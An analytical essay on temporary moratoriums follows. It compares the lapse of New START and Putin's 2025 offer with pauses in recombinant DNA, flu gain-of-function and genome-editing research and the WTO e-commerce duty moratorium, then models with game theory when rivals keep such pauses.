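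### Why warheads are harder to count than launchers

Launchers are large and usually easy for satellites to find. Missile silos take a long time to build, submarines return to known ports, and bombers need runways. Trucks that carry missiles are harder to follow, but analysts can recognise their bases. Each side can therefore estimate the number of the other's launchers without its permission.

Warheads are much smaller than missiles, and one missile can carry several. Suppose Arvenia, one of the two invented states, has 100 missiles that can each hold three warheads, and says it has put one on each. Belmark can confirm the 100 missiles by satellite, but there could be anywhere from 100 to 300 warheads, because a missile looks the same from above however many it carries. Under New START, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count the objects on its front end, which were covered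 to hide their design.

The 2020 freeze would have been even harder to verify. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, explained in Stanford University's *Hope for Nuclear Arms Control?* that a warhead effectively no longer counts under New START once a crew takes it off its missile and stores it. Monitors at a factory gate can notice new production, but they cannot tell how many warheads existed when the freeze began. For that they would probably need access to storage sites, which are among the most secret places in either country. One year would hardly have been long enough to settle this. Pifer expected the negotiations to be arduous and thought they might require new technology.

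The two sides lost most of their means of checking even the treaty's simpler limits. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and the exchanges of data ended that year, although both governments said they would keep to the central limits. From then on, each side could still count the other's launchers fairly well but could only estimate its deployed warheads. American officials judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024 but might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, by an amount small enough to be difficult to prove by satellite.

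### Putin's offer of September 2025

President Joe Biden had kept New START in force in February 2021 by agreeing with Putin to extend it for five years, without a warhead freeze. The treaty allowed only one such extension, as the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) notes. By 2025 the options were therefore a new treaty, a voluntary pause or no limits.

On 22 September 2025 Putin told his Security Council that Russia would observe the central limits for one year after 5 February 2026 and then decide whether to continue. The Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025) records two conditions. The United States had to act "in a similar spirit" and avoid steps that would upset the balance of deterrence. Putin told officials to watch American missile defence plans in particular, including interceptors in space.

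The first condition applied equally to both sides, but the second targeted one of Trump's favourite military projects, a missile shield partly based in space. Putin did not say how much work on the shield would count as a breach, so Russia could have left the pause almost whenever it liked. He also offered no inspections or data exchanges. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed in TASS's *Putin did not pre-notify Trump about New START extension* that Putin had not raised the idea with Trump beforehand. Gorbachev's 1985 test pause had a similar weakness.

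The first American reactions to Putin's offer were friendly. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said it sounded "pretty good" but left the answer to Trump, according to The Citizen's *Putin offers Trump one-year extension to nuclear weapons treaty* (2025). On 5 October, as he was leaving the White House, Trump told a reporter, "Sounds like a good idea to me." No formal reply followed, and on 21 October a Russian diplomat, Vorontsov (2025), presented the offer again at the United Nations.

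By January Trump was indifferent to New START's expiry. "If it expires, it expires," he told the New York Times, adding that he would make a better agreement and probably wanted "a couple of other players involved". *Trump on New START* (Kimball, 2026) contrasts this with his remark the previous July that the loss of nuclear restrictions was a big problem for the world.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump wrote that "rather than extend" the treaty, which he called badly negotiated and "grossly violated", American experts should work on a modernised one. Reuters treated the post as a rejection of Putin's offer, in Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, wrote that the treaty had expired without an American response. Both descriptions are defensible,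 because Trump clearly did not want to prolong the old arrangement, but he was rejecting an extension of the treaty, and Putin had proposed only that both sides keep to its limits.

### Since the treaty expired

American and Russian negotiators discussed the problem in Abu Dhabi that week, alongside talks about Ukraine. Axios reported that they had considered an informal deal to observe the limits for at least six months. Peskov replied that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). This objection was odd, since Putin himself had offered voluntary limits without a treaty. Peskov may have meant that Moscow wanted an explicit American promise in return. The two sides did agree that arms talks should start soon, and they restored a high-level military channel closed since 2021.

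On 11 February, Lavrov told the Russian parliament that the moratorium would remain "as long as the U.S. doesn't exceed these limits", PBS reported. This turned a proposed mutual pause into a unilateral one. It also left the length unclear, because the year Putin had offered would end on 5 February 2027 but Lavrov gave no end date.

Washington has mostly talked about a different agreement, one that takes account of China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February that an arrangement that ignored China's build-up would leave the United States and its allies less safe. On 19 October Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The next day Peskov called the situation "extremely dangerous" and urged an early start to talks, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Moscow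 still maintained that the United States had never answered its offer.

On 16 November the US ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, raised the possibility of a treaty among all the nuclear powers, RIA Novosti reported. The Shenzhen summit three days later brought no arms control talks. As of the start of December 2026, Russia says it is conditionally observing the old limits, and the United States has made no matching promise. Without inspections, outsiders cannot tell whether either country has gone above 1,550 warheads.

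### Verification or China?

Verification was the stated obstacle in 2020, and the technical problem was real. But governments have accepted unchecked promises before, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991. The events of 2025 and 2026 also count against verification as the main obstacle. If it had been, Washington could have accepted the limits Putin proposed on condition that inspections resume. Trump complained of violations but made no such offer publicly. Perhaps he thought it pointless to ask while the war in Ukraine continued.

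The US wish to include China explains the second failure better than the first. By October 2020 Washington had stopped insisting that China take part before it would extend New START, but in 2026 China was its main argument for a new treaty. The Los Angeles Times put China's arsenal at over 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020, an increase of roughly 70 a year. Another year of limits would have made little difference to the balance, because at that rate China would have had about 700 warheads in all at the end of it, while the United States could have kept up to 1,550 deployed and more in storage.

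A series of one-year extensions would be more serious, because American planners would have to deter two large arsenals under a limit negotiated for one. Still, waiting for China could take a very long time. In November 2020 Fu Cong, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, urged Washington to accept Russia's call for an unconditional extension. He called it "a big 'if'" when asked whether China would join three-way talks if the other two agreed to reduce their arsenals.

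### Who needed the pause?

American domestic politics probably mattered most in 2020. Biden had promised to extend New START without conditions, so Russia could expect a better deal than the one-year pause O'Brien and Billingslea were offering if it waited. Waiting was risky because Trump might win, and Billingslea had warned that the United States would demand more after the election and would quickly add warheads if the treaty lapsed. Even if Biden won, he would have only 16 days between his inauguration and the expiry date. Russia waited, and got the five-year extension it had originally wanted without a freeze.

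There was no similar prospect in 2025, because Trump had more than three years left in office. Either side could now appear restrained while giving up little. Trump called Putin's offer a "good idea", which committed him to nothing. The offer required little of Russia beyond staying at levels it had already said it was observing. The limits may have constrained the United States more, because it had room to expand. To meet them, it had converted 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted, and Russia complained that the conversions were not legitimate. If the United States could reverse some of these conversions, it had a reason to keep that option open.

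Lavrov's statement of February 2026 gave the United States even less reason to reply. As long as Russia says it will respect the limits until the United States exceeds them, Washington can benefit from whatever Russian restraint there is without promising any of its own. It therefore loses very little by leaving the letter unanswered, at least until Moscow sets a date for ending its restraint.

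## How have temporary pauses worked for science and technology outside the arms race?

Biologists and trade ministers have also used temporary pauses, among colleagues and competitors rather than armed rivals. If one party broke such a pause, the others might lose a discovery or some revenue, but they would not become vulnerable to attack. The table compares six cases, including one pause that scientists called for but governments never jointly adopted.

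| Pause | Who paused | Stated length | Actual length | Who could enforce it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists in many countries | Until someone had assessed the hazards | 7 months to the Asilomar conference, 24 to the US guidelines | Nobody formally, though funders had influence | US guidelines, and similar ones abroad |
| More transmissible bird flu, 2012 | Flu researchers | 60 days | 12 months | Nobody | Separate national rules |
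| US virus funding, 2014 | US government agencies | Until a new policy | 38 months | The agencies | Case-by-case review |
| US virus funding, 2025 | US government agencies | About four months | Almost 15 months, and longer for some work | The agencies | A ban on federal funding |
| Heritable genome editing, 2019 and 2025 | No group of governments | Five years, then ten | Never began as a joint pause | Only national regulators | National laws, many of them older |
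| Duties on electronic transmissions, 1998 | All WTO members | Usually about two years at a time | Almost 28 years, with two gaps | Nobody | Agreements among some members |

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s scientists learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. They usually used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to work with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that the genes might get into such bacteria. Berg held off because he could not be sure his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

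In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories asked only for caution in experiments that put animal genes into bacteria, so much of the field could continue.

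They set no end date for the pause, but they asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also wanted an international meeting early the next year. About 150 people attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under strict rules.

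The guidelines NIH issued in July 1976 matched each kind of experiment to a level of precaution, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Their account is not independent evidence, because both had helped to organise Asilomar, and nobody inspected laboratories to check compliance. Their claim is still plausible, because a biologist in 1974 gained little from an experiment without publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

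The field could stop partly because it was small and its leaders went first. Berg, Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to develop the technique, all signed the letter, so nobody could accuse the leading laboratories of holding back the rest. The work also depended on public money, since NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support. Fredrickson, who was NIH director when the guidelines came out, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) a community in which scientists already judged one another's grant applications and expected to regulate themselves.

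*Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that company representatives attended Asilomar, but hardly any business depended on recombinant DNA yet. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which did depend on it. If the scientists had waited a few years, they would have had to persuade firms that answered to investors, could keep results secret and did not rely on NIH grants.

Fredrickson recalls that the guidelines were followed by about five years of hearings, draft bills and lawsuits, as politicians and the public asked why scientists should write their own rules. But Congress passed no restrictive law, and NIH loosened the guidelines as evidence accumulated. By 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. This is a favourable case for pauses because the danger turned out to be small. The rules therefore became easier to follow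 every year, and nobody had to enforce a lasting restriction on people who wanted to break it.

### Flu viruses and the problem of definition

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012 they and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board promoted the idea with them, and they modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA pause.

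The pause in H5N1 research was narrow. According to Nature's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), it covered experiments that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Researchers could keep studying strains that emerged in nature. They could also publish, and both papers on the earlier experiments appeared in full within five months, which made their methods public while new experiments were on hold.

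Sixty days was far too short to agree on rules, and no single committee was responsible for writing them for everyone. The researchers extended the pause without naming a new end date. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka pointed out in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that governments had already reached different conclusions. Dutch advisers thought an enhanced level-3 laboratory was safe enough, while Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest, for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people.

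In January 2013 the same three scientists joined others in declaring the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, arguing that some countries had met its aims and others were close. Researchers in the United States, which had not yet decided on its conditions for the work, were to keep waiting. The international pause had become a set of national ones, and whether scientists could resume depended on where they worked and who funded them.

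The Obama administration imposed the next pause in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work reasonably expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the dangerous diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years.

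Agencies could exempt research they considered urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said in December 2017 that the pause had at first halted 21 projects and that NIH had let ten of them resume before the pause ended.

The words "reasonably expect" also mattered. In 2016 NIH officials decided that the pause did not cover a project of EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit whose partners in Wuhan were combining parts of different bat coronaviruses. The officials did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous, but they told the researchers to stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus. Whether the pause applied thus depended on a prediction about the experiment's outcome, and the applicant supplied much of the evidence for that prediction.

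In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review of individual proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding halt, under a broader definition, and gave officials about four months to write a new policy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology.

The policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by seven outcomes. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists outcomes including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* explains that earlier rules relied mainly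 on lists of pathogens. A list is easy to apply but misses any virus that is not on it. Defining the research by outcome closes that gap, but officials must again predict results.

That uncertainty is prolonging the pause for some laboratories. NIH promised guidance within 120 days, or by 25 November, in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Until the agency sets detailed requirements, all the work it has identified as potentially dangerous stays on hold, including projects that may turn out to be allowed. The guidelines that followed the 1974 pause also barred some experiments, but they mostly set conditions for resuming. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research altogether, so scientists who accept a halt in the hope of such conditions cannot count on getting them.

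### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so any child passes the change on. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. *Trust in Science* describes how the early debate resembled that of the 1970s, moving from informal talks among scientists to a published call for restraint and then a large conference. It did not have the same result. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited.

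In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, asked governments to pledge not to allow such pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Laboratory research could continue, as could treatments that do not affect a patient's descendants. The proposal had an unusually careful expiry rule. After the fixed period, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, weighed the case openly and found broad support among its people.

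No group of governments took the pledge, and the suggested period would have been over five years later. In May 2025, two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium.

The calls helped somewhat by making clear to journals, funders and investors that leading researchers considered such pregnancies unacceptable, which matters to anyone who wants a career in the field. But the organizations that endorsed the calls gave up little, because most of their members work on treatments for existing patients and would suffer if another scandal discredited genome editing in general. The organizations also could not bind outsiders. In October 2025 the Californian company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, although it said it would first establish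 whether the procedure could be safe.

National law provided the restraint that courts could enforce. In 2020 the ethicist Françoise Baylis, another 2019 signatory, and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable editing. China imprisoned He for three years and then added a specific offence to its criminal code. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop regulators from considering any application for heritable editing. This is also a one-year pause, which legislators renew with little debate and no instruction to write permanent rules.

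### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the longest record of simply renewing a pause. In May 1998 its members declared that they would continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, music and films. This pause kept governments from taxing a technology, much as the one-year suspension of export controls that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2025 kept them from withholding goods. The WTO's members also began a work programme on electronic commerce and divided it among five WTO bodies.

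Ministers had to renew the pause at their conferences, roughly every two years. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, recounts that it lapsed after the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 because ministers failed to agree on other subjects. Members restored it about two years after Seattle and within a year of Cancún. No member has ever charged duties, even during these gaps. A member that broke the pause would not have faced a WTO case. Jose thinks practical difficulty did more than the pause to prevent duties, since a customs officer cannot easily stop a download at the border.

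Members also never agreed on what the pause covered. When someone in Jakarta buys a film from an American website, the "transmission" could mean the stream of data, worth very little, or the film itself. Indonesia held that the pause covered only the data, and created a tariff category for some digital goods but charged nothing. The United States wanted the pause to cover the content too.

The WTO's pause on e-commerce duties mattered more as trade moved online. Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that developing countries could have collected 10 billion dollars in duties in 2017, and OECD research suggesting that ordinary sales taxes could largely make up the loss. Because renewal needed every member's consent, members used it as leverage. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block it, and members tied their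 support for the pause to the fate of the work programme, and vice versa. That year ministers added a date on which the pause would expire unless renewed. In 2024 they set the next expiry for their 2026 conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

The conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and ended early on 30 March without a decision. By then the main players all accepted an extension. The United States had given up its demand for a permanent one and wanted the pause to run to the end of 2030. Brazil and Turkey wanted the usual two years. *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey, 2026) reports that India, long an opponent, was ready to accept 2030 if members linked it to a separate dispute over intellectual property. India's exports of digitally delivered services had reached $328 billion in 2025, so it now had much to lose from other countries'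 duties.

The US trade representative's office complained in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that Brazil and Turkey had blocked an agreement among 164 members. One could equally say that Washington rejected two more years because it wanted almost five. Either way, a pause that had lasted nearly 28 years lapsed over a difference of less than three years. The chairman blamed a lack of time. Cameroon was more candid in a paper that September, quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), which said that most ministers at recent conferences, including this one, had left after about two days, before the decisions were made.

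Since then, groups of members have made their own arrangements. The United States, Britain, Japan and others promised not to charge one another duties from 8 May. Jose counts 23 members in that pact, while the International Chamber of Commerce counted 19 just before it began and called it a "sticking plaster" (ICC (2026)). A group of 67 members is putting into effect a wider agreement on electronic commerce that permanently bans duties among those who join. In July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned that agreement's standing within the WTO, according to *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) on Trade β Blog.

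Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Brazil still opposed a four-year one. The EU (2026) insisted in July that only a pause covering all members would work in the long run. The WTO's General Council met again in early October but made no decisions (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). In July there was still little sign that any country was rushing to charge duties, so the expiry has so far brought uncertainty more than higher prices.

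### Writing rules or renewing

The recombinant DNA pause and the 2014 US funding pause both ended when a body with power over the research finished writing rules. Attaching a task to a pause is not enough to end it, however. The WTO pause also had a task, but after 27 years of discussion its members had still not agreed on what an electronic transmission was.

The pauses differed in what participants lost by leaving the task unfinished. Biologists wanted to resume their experiments but could not until the rules were ready, so they pressed for the rules to be finished. WTO members had given up a tax that none of them was collecting, so they could renew the pause and postpone the definition without losing anything that year. The American nuclear-testing law of 1992 had artificially created pressure like that on the biologists by setting a cutoff date.

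Pressure to finish can also produce poor rules or an early exit. The flu researchers were so eager to resume work that they accepted different standards in different countries. Simple renewal avoids this, and for a government that only wanted to keep duties off downloads, almost 28 years was an excellent result. Simple renewal suits an activity that few parties are eager to resume and whose stakes stay low. Once the stakes rose, every member could demand something in return for each renewal, and the question of scope that members had put off in 1998 was harder to settle because money now depended on it.

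Whoever sets a pause also needs authority over those who might resume the paused activity. NIH could refuse a grant, and the WTO needed the agreement of all 166 members. The scientific societies that endorsed a halt to heritable genome editing could neither refuse grants nor secure such an agreement, so they addressed their calls to governments.

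## When does each side gain by keeping a pause?

No court can make a government keep a moratorium, so a pause usually lasts only while each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. That depends partly on what each side wants most. Arvenia and Belmark, the two invented states on either side of a strait, can each stop placing missile launchers or carry on, which gives four possible outcomes. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares two games in which the players rank such outcomes differently.

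| Outcome | Arvenia's ranking in a Stag Hunt | Arvenia's ranking in a Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 1st | 2nd |
| Arvenia carries on, Belmark stops | 2nd | 1st |
| Both carry on | 3rd | 3rd |
| Arvenia stops, Belmark carries on | 4th | 4th |

The Stag Hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could run off after a rabbit. In this game, Arvenia would rather stop if Belmark stops, and will cheat only if it fears that Belmark is cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Arvenia prefers to carry on whatever Belmark does, because it gets ahead if Belmark stops and avoids falling behind if Belmark carries on. Belmark reasons the same way, so both carry on, although both would be better off if both stopped.

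In a Stag Hunt, inspectors can secure the pause by proving that Belmark has stopped, because Arvenia then has no reason to continue the paused activity. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Arvenia would only learn from the same proof that it could gain by cheating.

Governments sometimes overlook the best outcome. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both did, and favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build, which would have left the military balance unchanged and saved both countries a good deal of money.

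Jervis points out that cooperation becomes possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, since each can punish the other's cheating later. A time-limited pause also gives the two sides many chances to respond to each other, but both know when the last one will be.

### The problem of the last day

Suppose that each month is worth P to Arvenia while both sides keep the pause, R while both race, and D while Arvenia cheats in secret. D is greater than P, and P is greater than R. If Arvenia cheats, Belmark discovers it after L months and the two race for the rest of the period. With T months left, and T at least as large as L, Arvenia can compare two totals:

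keep the pause to the end: T × P

cheat now: L × D + (T − L) × R

Keeping the pause therefore pays if

T(P − R) ≥ L(D − R)

The left-hand side is how much more the rest of the pause is worth than a race. The right-hand side is how much more a party gains by cheating than it would from a race, before the other party finds out.

Suppose P = 3, R = 1, D = 6 and L = 2. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real pause. With twelve months left, keeping the pause is worth 36 and cheating is worth 22. With five months left, both are worth 15. With four left, keeping is worth 12 and cheating is worth 14. A state would therefore keep the pause only with five or more months left, assuming it keeps its word in a tie.

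Both states can foresee this problem in the last few months, so it affects the whole pause. If neither can trust the other after month 7, a twelve-month pause is really a seven-month pause. The same calculation applies to a seven-month pause, so neither can trust the other after month 2. A two-month pause is too short to be worth keeping even on its first day, so the pause never starts.

How much the pause shrinks at each step depends on when a state starts cheating. If it can start only on the first day of a month, the pause shrinks from twelve months to eight, then four, then none. A state would do better still by waiting until two months before the end, when discovery comes too late to matter, and the pause would then shrink by two months at a time. In all three versions, it eventually shrinks to nothing.

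States can avoid this collapse if a valuable benefit follows the pause and any state caught cheating loses it. A state gains most by cheating for exactly the last two months, which yields L(D − P), or 6 here. A later benefit worth at least 6 therefore makes compliance the better choice on every day of the pause. For comparison, a full year of mutual restraint is worth 24 more than a year of racing.

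It must be possible to withdraw the benefit until two months after the pause ends, because cheating in the final weeks would not be detected sooner. A side that already has its reward has less reason to keep the pause. France already had the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Chirac announced a last series of nuclear tests in June 1995, although as a new president he might have ordered them anyway.

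### Length, renewal and detection

A longer pause gives each side more to lose at the start, but it doesn't make the end any safer. The incentive to keep a 24-month pause is as weak in its last five months as it is in the last five months of a 12-month pause. Faster detection helps throughout, as the table shows for the same values of P, R and D.

| Months before discovery | Months that must remain for keeping to pay | Later benefit needed to prevent all cheating |
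|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 | 18 |

If discovery takes six months, a one-year pause without a later benefit is not worth keeping even on the first day.

Strictly, L is the time until the other side responds, which can be much longer than the time until it finds out. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents stop. The INF Treaty supports this, since Washington withdrew five years after it first publicly accused Russia of a violation. A state that expects such a delay will worry less about satellites detecting its violations.

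The prospect of renewal can supply the later benefit. Suppose each year's pause has a one-in-five chance of being renewed for another year, provided nobody has been caught cheating. With the same illustrative numbers, the chance of that extra year and any further years is worth exactly 6 (0.2 × 24 ÷ 0.8). Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, called this kind of measure lengthening the shadow of the future. It works only while nobody knows which year will be the last. Once the parties announce a final extension, they no longer have a later benefit to lose by cheating.

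A side that is behind in the race and wants the pause to end on time faces a problem, because a certain end date also makes cheating more tempting. Requiring both sides' consent to renew the pause is probably the best compromise, because it leaves the final date uncertain and still lets either side leave.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out honest mistakes. If monitors wrongly report cheating in 5 per cent of months, and each report ends the pause, a twelve-month pause has a 46 per cent chance of ending early even if both sides comply. Quick punishment deters cheating but makes false alarms more damaging, so the parties need a way to investigate reports before they resume the paused activity.

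The model also assumes that the two sides start level and place the same value on each outcome. If Belmark is behind and catching up, it may prefer a race to a pause, and then no detection system would persuade it to stop. The model further assumes that a side caught cheating keeps no advantage. In reality it would still have the launchers, so secret cheating would often be worth more than D.

It also doesn't include the harm to the side that keeps its word when the other cheats. Jervis thought that fear of this harm did the most to drive rivals apart, and that a state that can survive being cheated can afford to wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could tolerate minor trouble on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, reacted to every disturbance. Two states could therefore face the same chance of being cheated and reach opposite decisions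 about a pause.

Finally, the numbers are fixed, so they don't account for changes of government. Jervis treated such changes as an obstacle, since no leader can bind a successor. Jane Vaynman, a political scientist, is more hopeful. According to New Books Network's summary of her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can make arms control possible.

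Governments have not reasoned backwards from a pause's last day as thoroughly as the model assumes. Under the model, Eisenhower's test pause should have collapsed as its expiry approached, but it continued for twenty months after the American commitment lapsed. Avoiding blame for resuming tests may have been the later benefit that sustained the pause, at least until the Berlin crisis made new tests more valuable to Moscow.

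### Osgood's small first steps

The discussion so far has assumed that both states stop on the same day. Charles Osgood designed GRIT, his strategy of small, announced first steps, for rivals who cannot arrange this because neither wants to go first. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard, that "every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction" (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, The Harvard Crimson, 1961). This gave him some hope that if each side habitually answered a new weapon with one of its own, it might also answer a reduction with a reduction.

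The Clinton St. Quarterly quotes two further rules from his 1962 book. The steps should include science, culture and trade as well as weapons, and the rival should be unable to predict the next one before it is announced. Variety presumably prevents a series of concessions from repeatedly weakening the same part of the country's defences.

Small steps suit a Stag Hunt especially well. A rival that would like to stop but fears being cheated can see one promise kept, then reciprocate at little risk. Jervis recommended splitting one large deal into several small ones for the same reason. Each side can check whether the other has delivered, and has little to gain from cheating on one step if it would then lose all the later ones.

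Experiments broadly support Osgood. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people play against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the second stage, some met an opponent that announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation, while the others' opponent played as before. People cooperated more with the conciliatory opponent, even when they chose second and could safely exploit it. The difference persisted in the last stage, when both opponents cooperated every time.

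This result is encouraging because a real government that goes first is exposed in the same way. But there were only about 16 people in each combination of strategy and order of play, assuming equal groups, and they faced no military risk. Lindskold also tested announcements, concessions and retaliation together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory research and studies of relations between countries. He concluded that the most reliable approach was to reciprocate what the rival does and use one-sided gestures to escape a deadlock. That is more cautious than Osgood's advice to continue such gestures for a considerable time regardless of the response.

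The usual historical example is Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later, and the two governments agreed within ten days of the speech to install a hotline. By autumn the exchange had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought it had worked too well, because Moscow began making its own offers and Washington feared losing control. Kennedy was hardly testing Osgood's theory deliberately, though. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he heard of GRIT only many years later.

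If one side pauses first, its rival may accept the concession without joining. Suppose Arvenia stops alone for five months and promises to continue if Belmark joins. With the numbers used above, Belmark gains 6 a month by carrying on, just as it would if it cheated and nobody responded for five months. Joining is better for Belmark only if it expects the joint pause to last at least twelve and a half months. Washington faced a similar choice during the Soviet test pause of 1985. If Arvenia follows Osgood's last rule and continues its pause whatever happens, Belmark has no reason in this model to join.

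In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), Horowitz made a broader objection. He credited such initiatives with helping to produce the hotline and the 1963 test ban, but thought their advocates assumed the Soviet Union would be willing and able to follow. In his view, the Cold War was a conflict of national interests that goodwill alone could not settle. Osgood's best defence is that the first steps carry little risk for either side. They can reveal a shared interest, though not create one, and a government that gets no answer can stop after two or three steps.

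### Checks that reveal too much

Rivals seldom open their bases to each other, even when they fear secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show the inspecting side how to attack. This risk gives a state reason to refuse inspection, even if it has nothing forbidden to hide.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state complies if

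[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon, and τ is the chance that monitors catch the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save through the deal, all of which can go towards rewarding compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if caught, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

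Suppose, again for illustration, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is one in ten. Monitors then need at least a one-in-three chance of catching the work in each period. If λ doubles to one in five, they need at least a seven-in-eight chance. A state that can arm quickly must therefore accept much closer inspection.

Inspection can also be too intrusive, because the watching state may learn enough that it would do better to use that knowledge in an attack or an arms race than to keep the deal. If confidence in compliance requires more inspection than is safe, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would leave its rival no worse off militarily than if there had been no deal.

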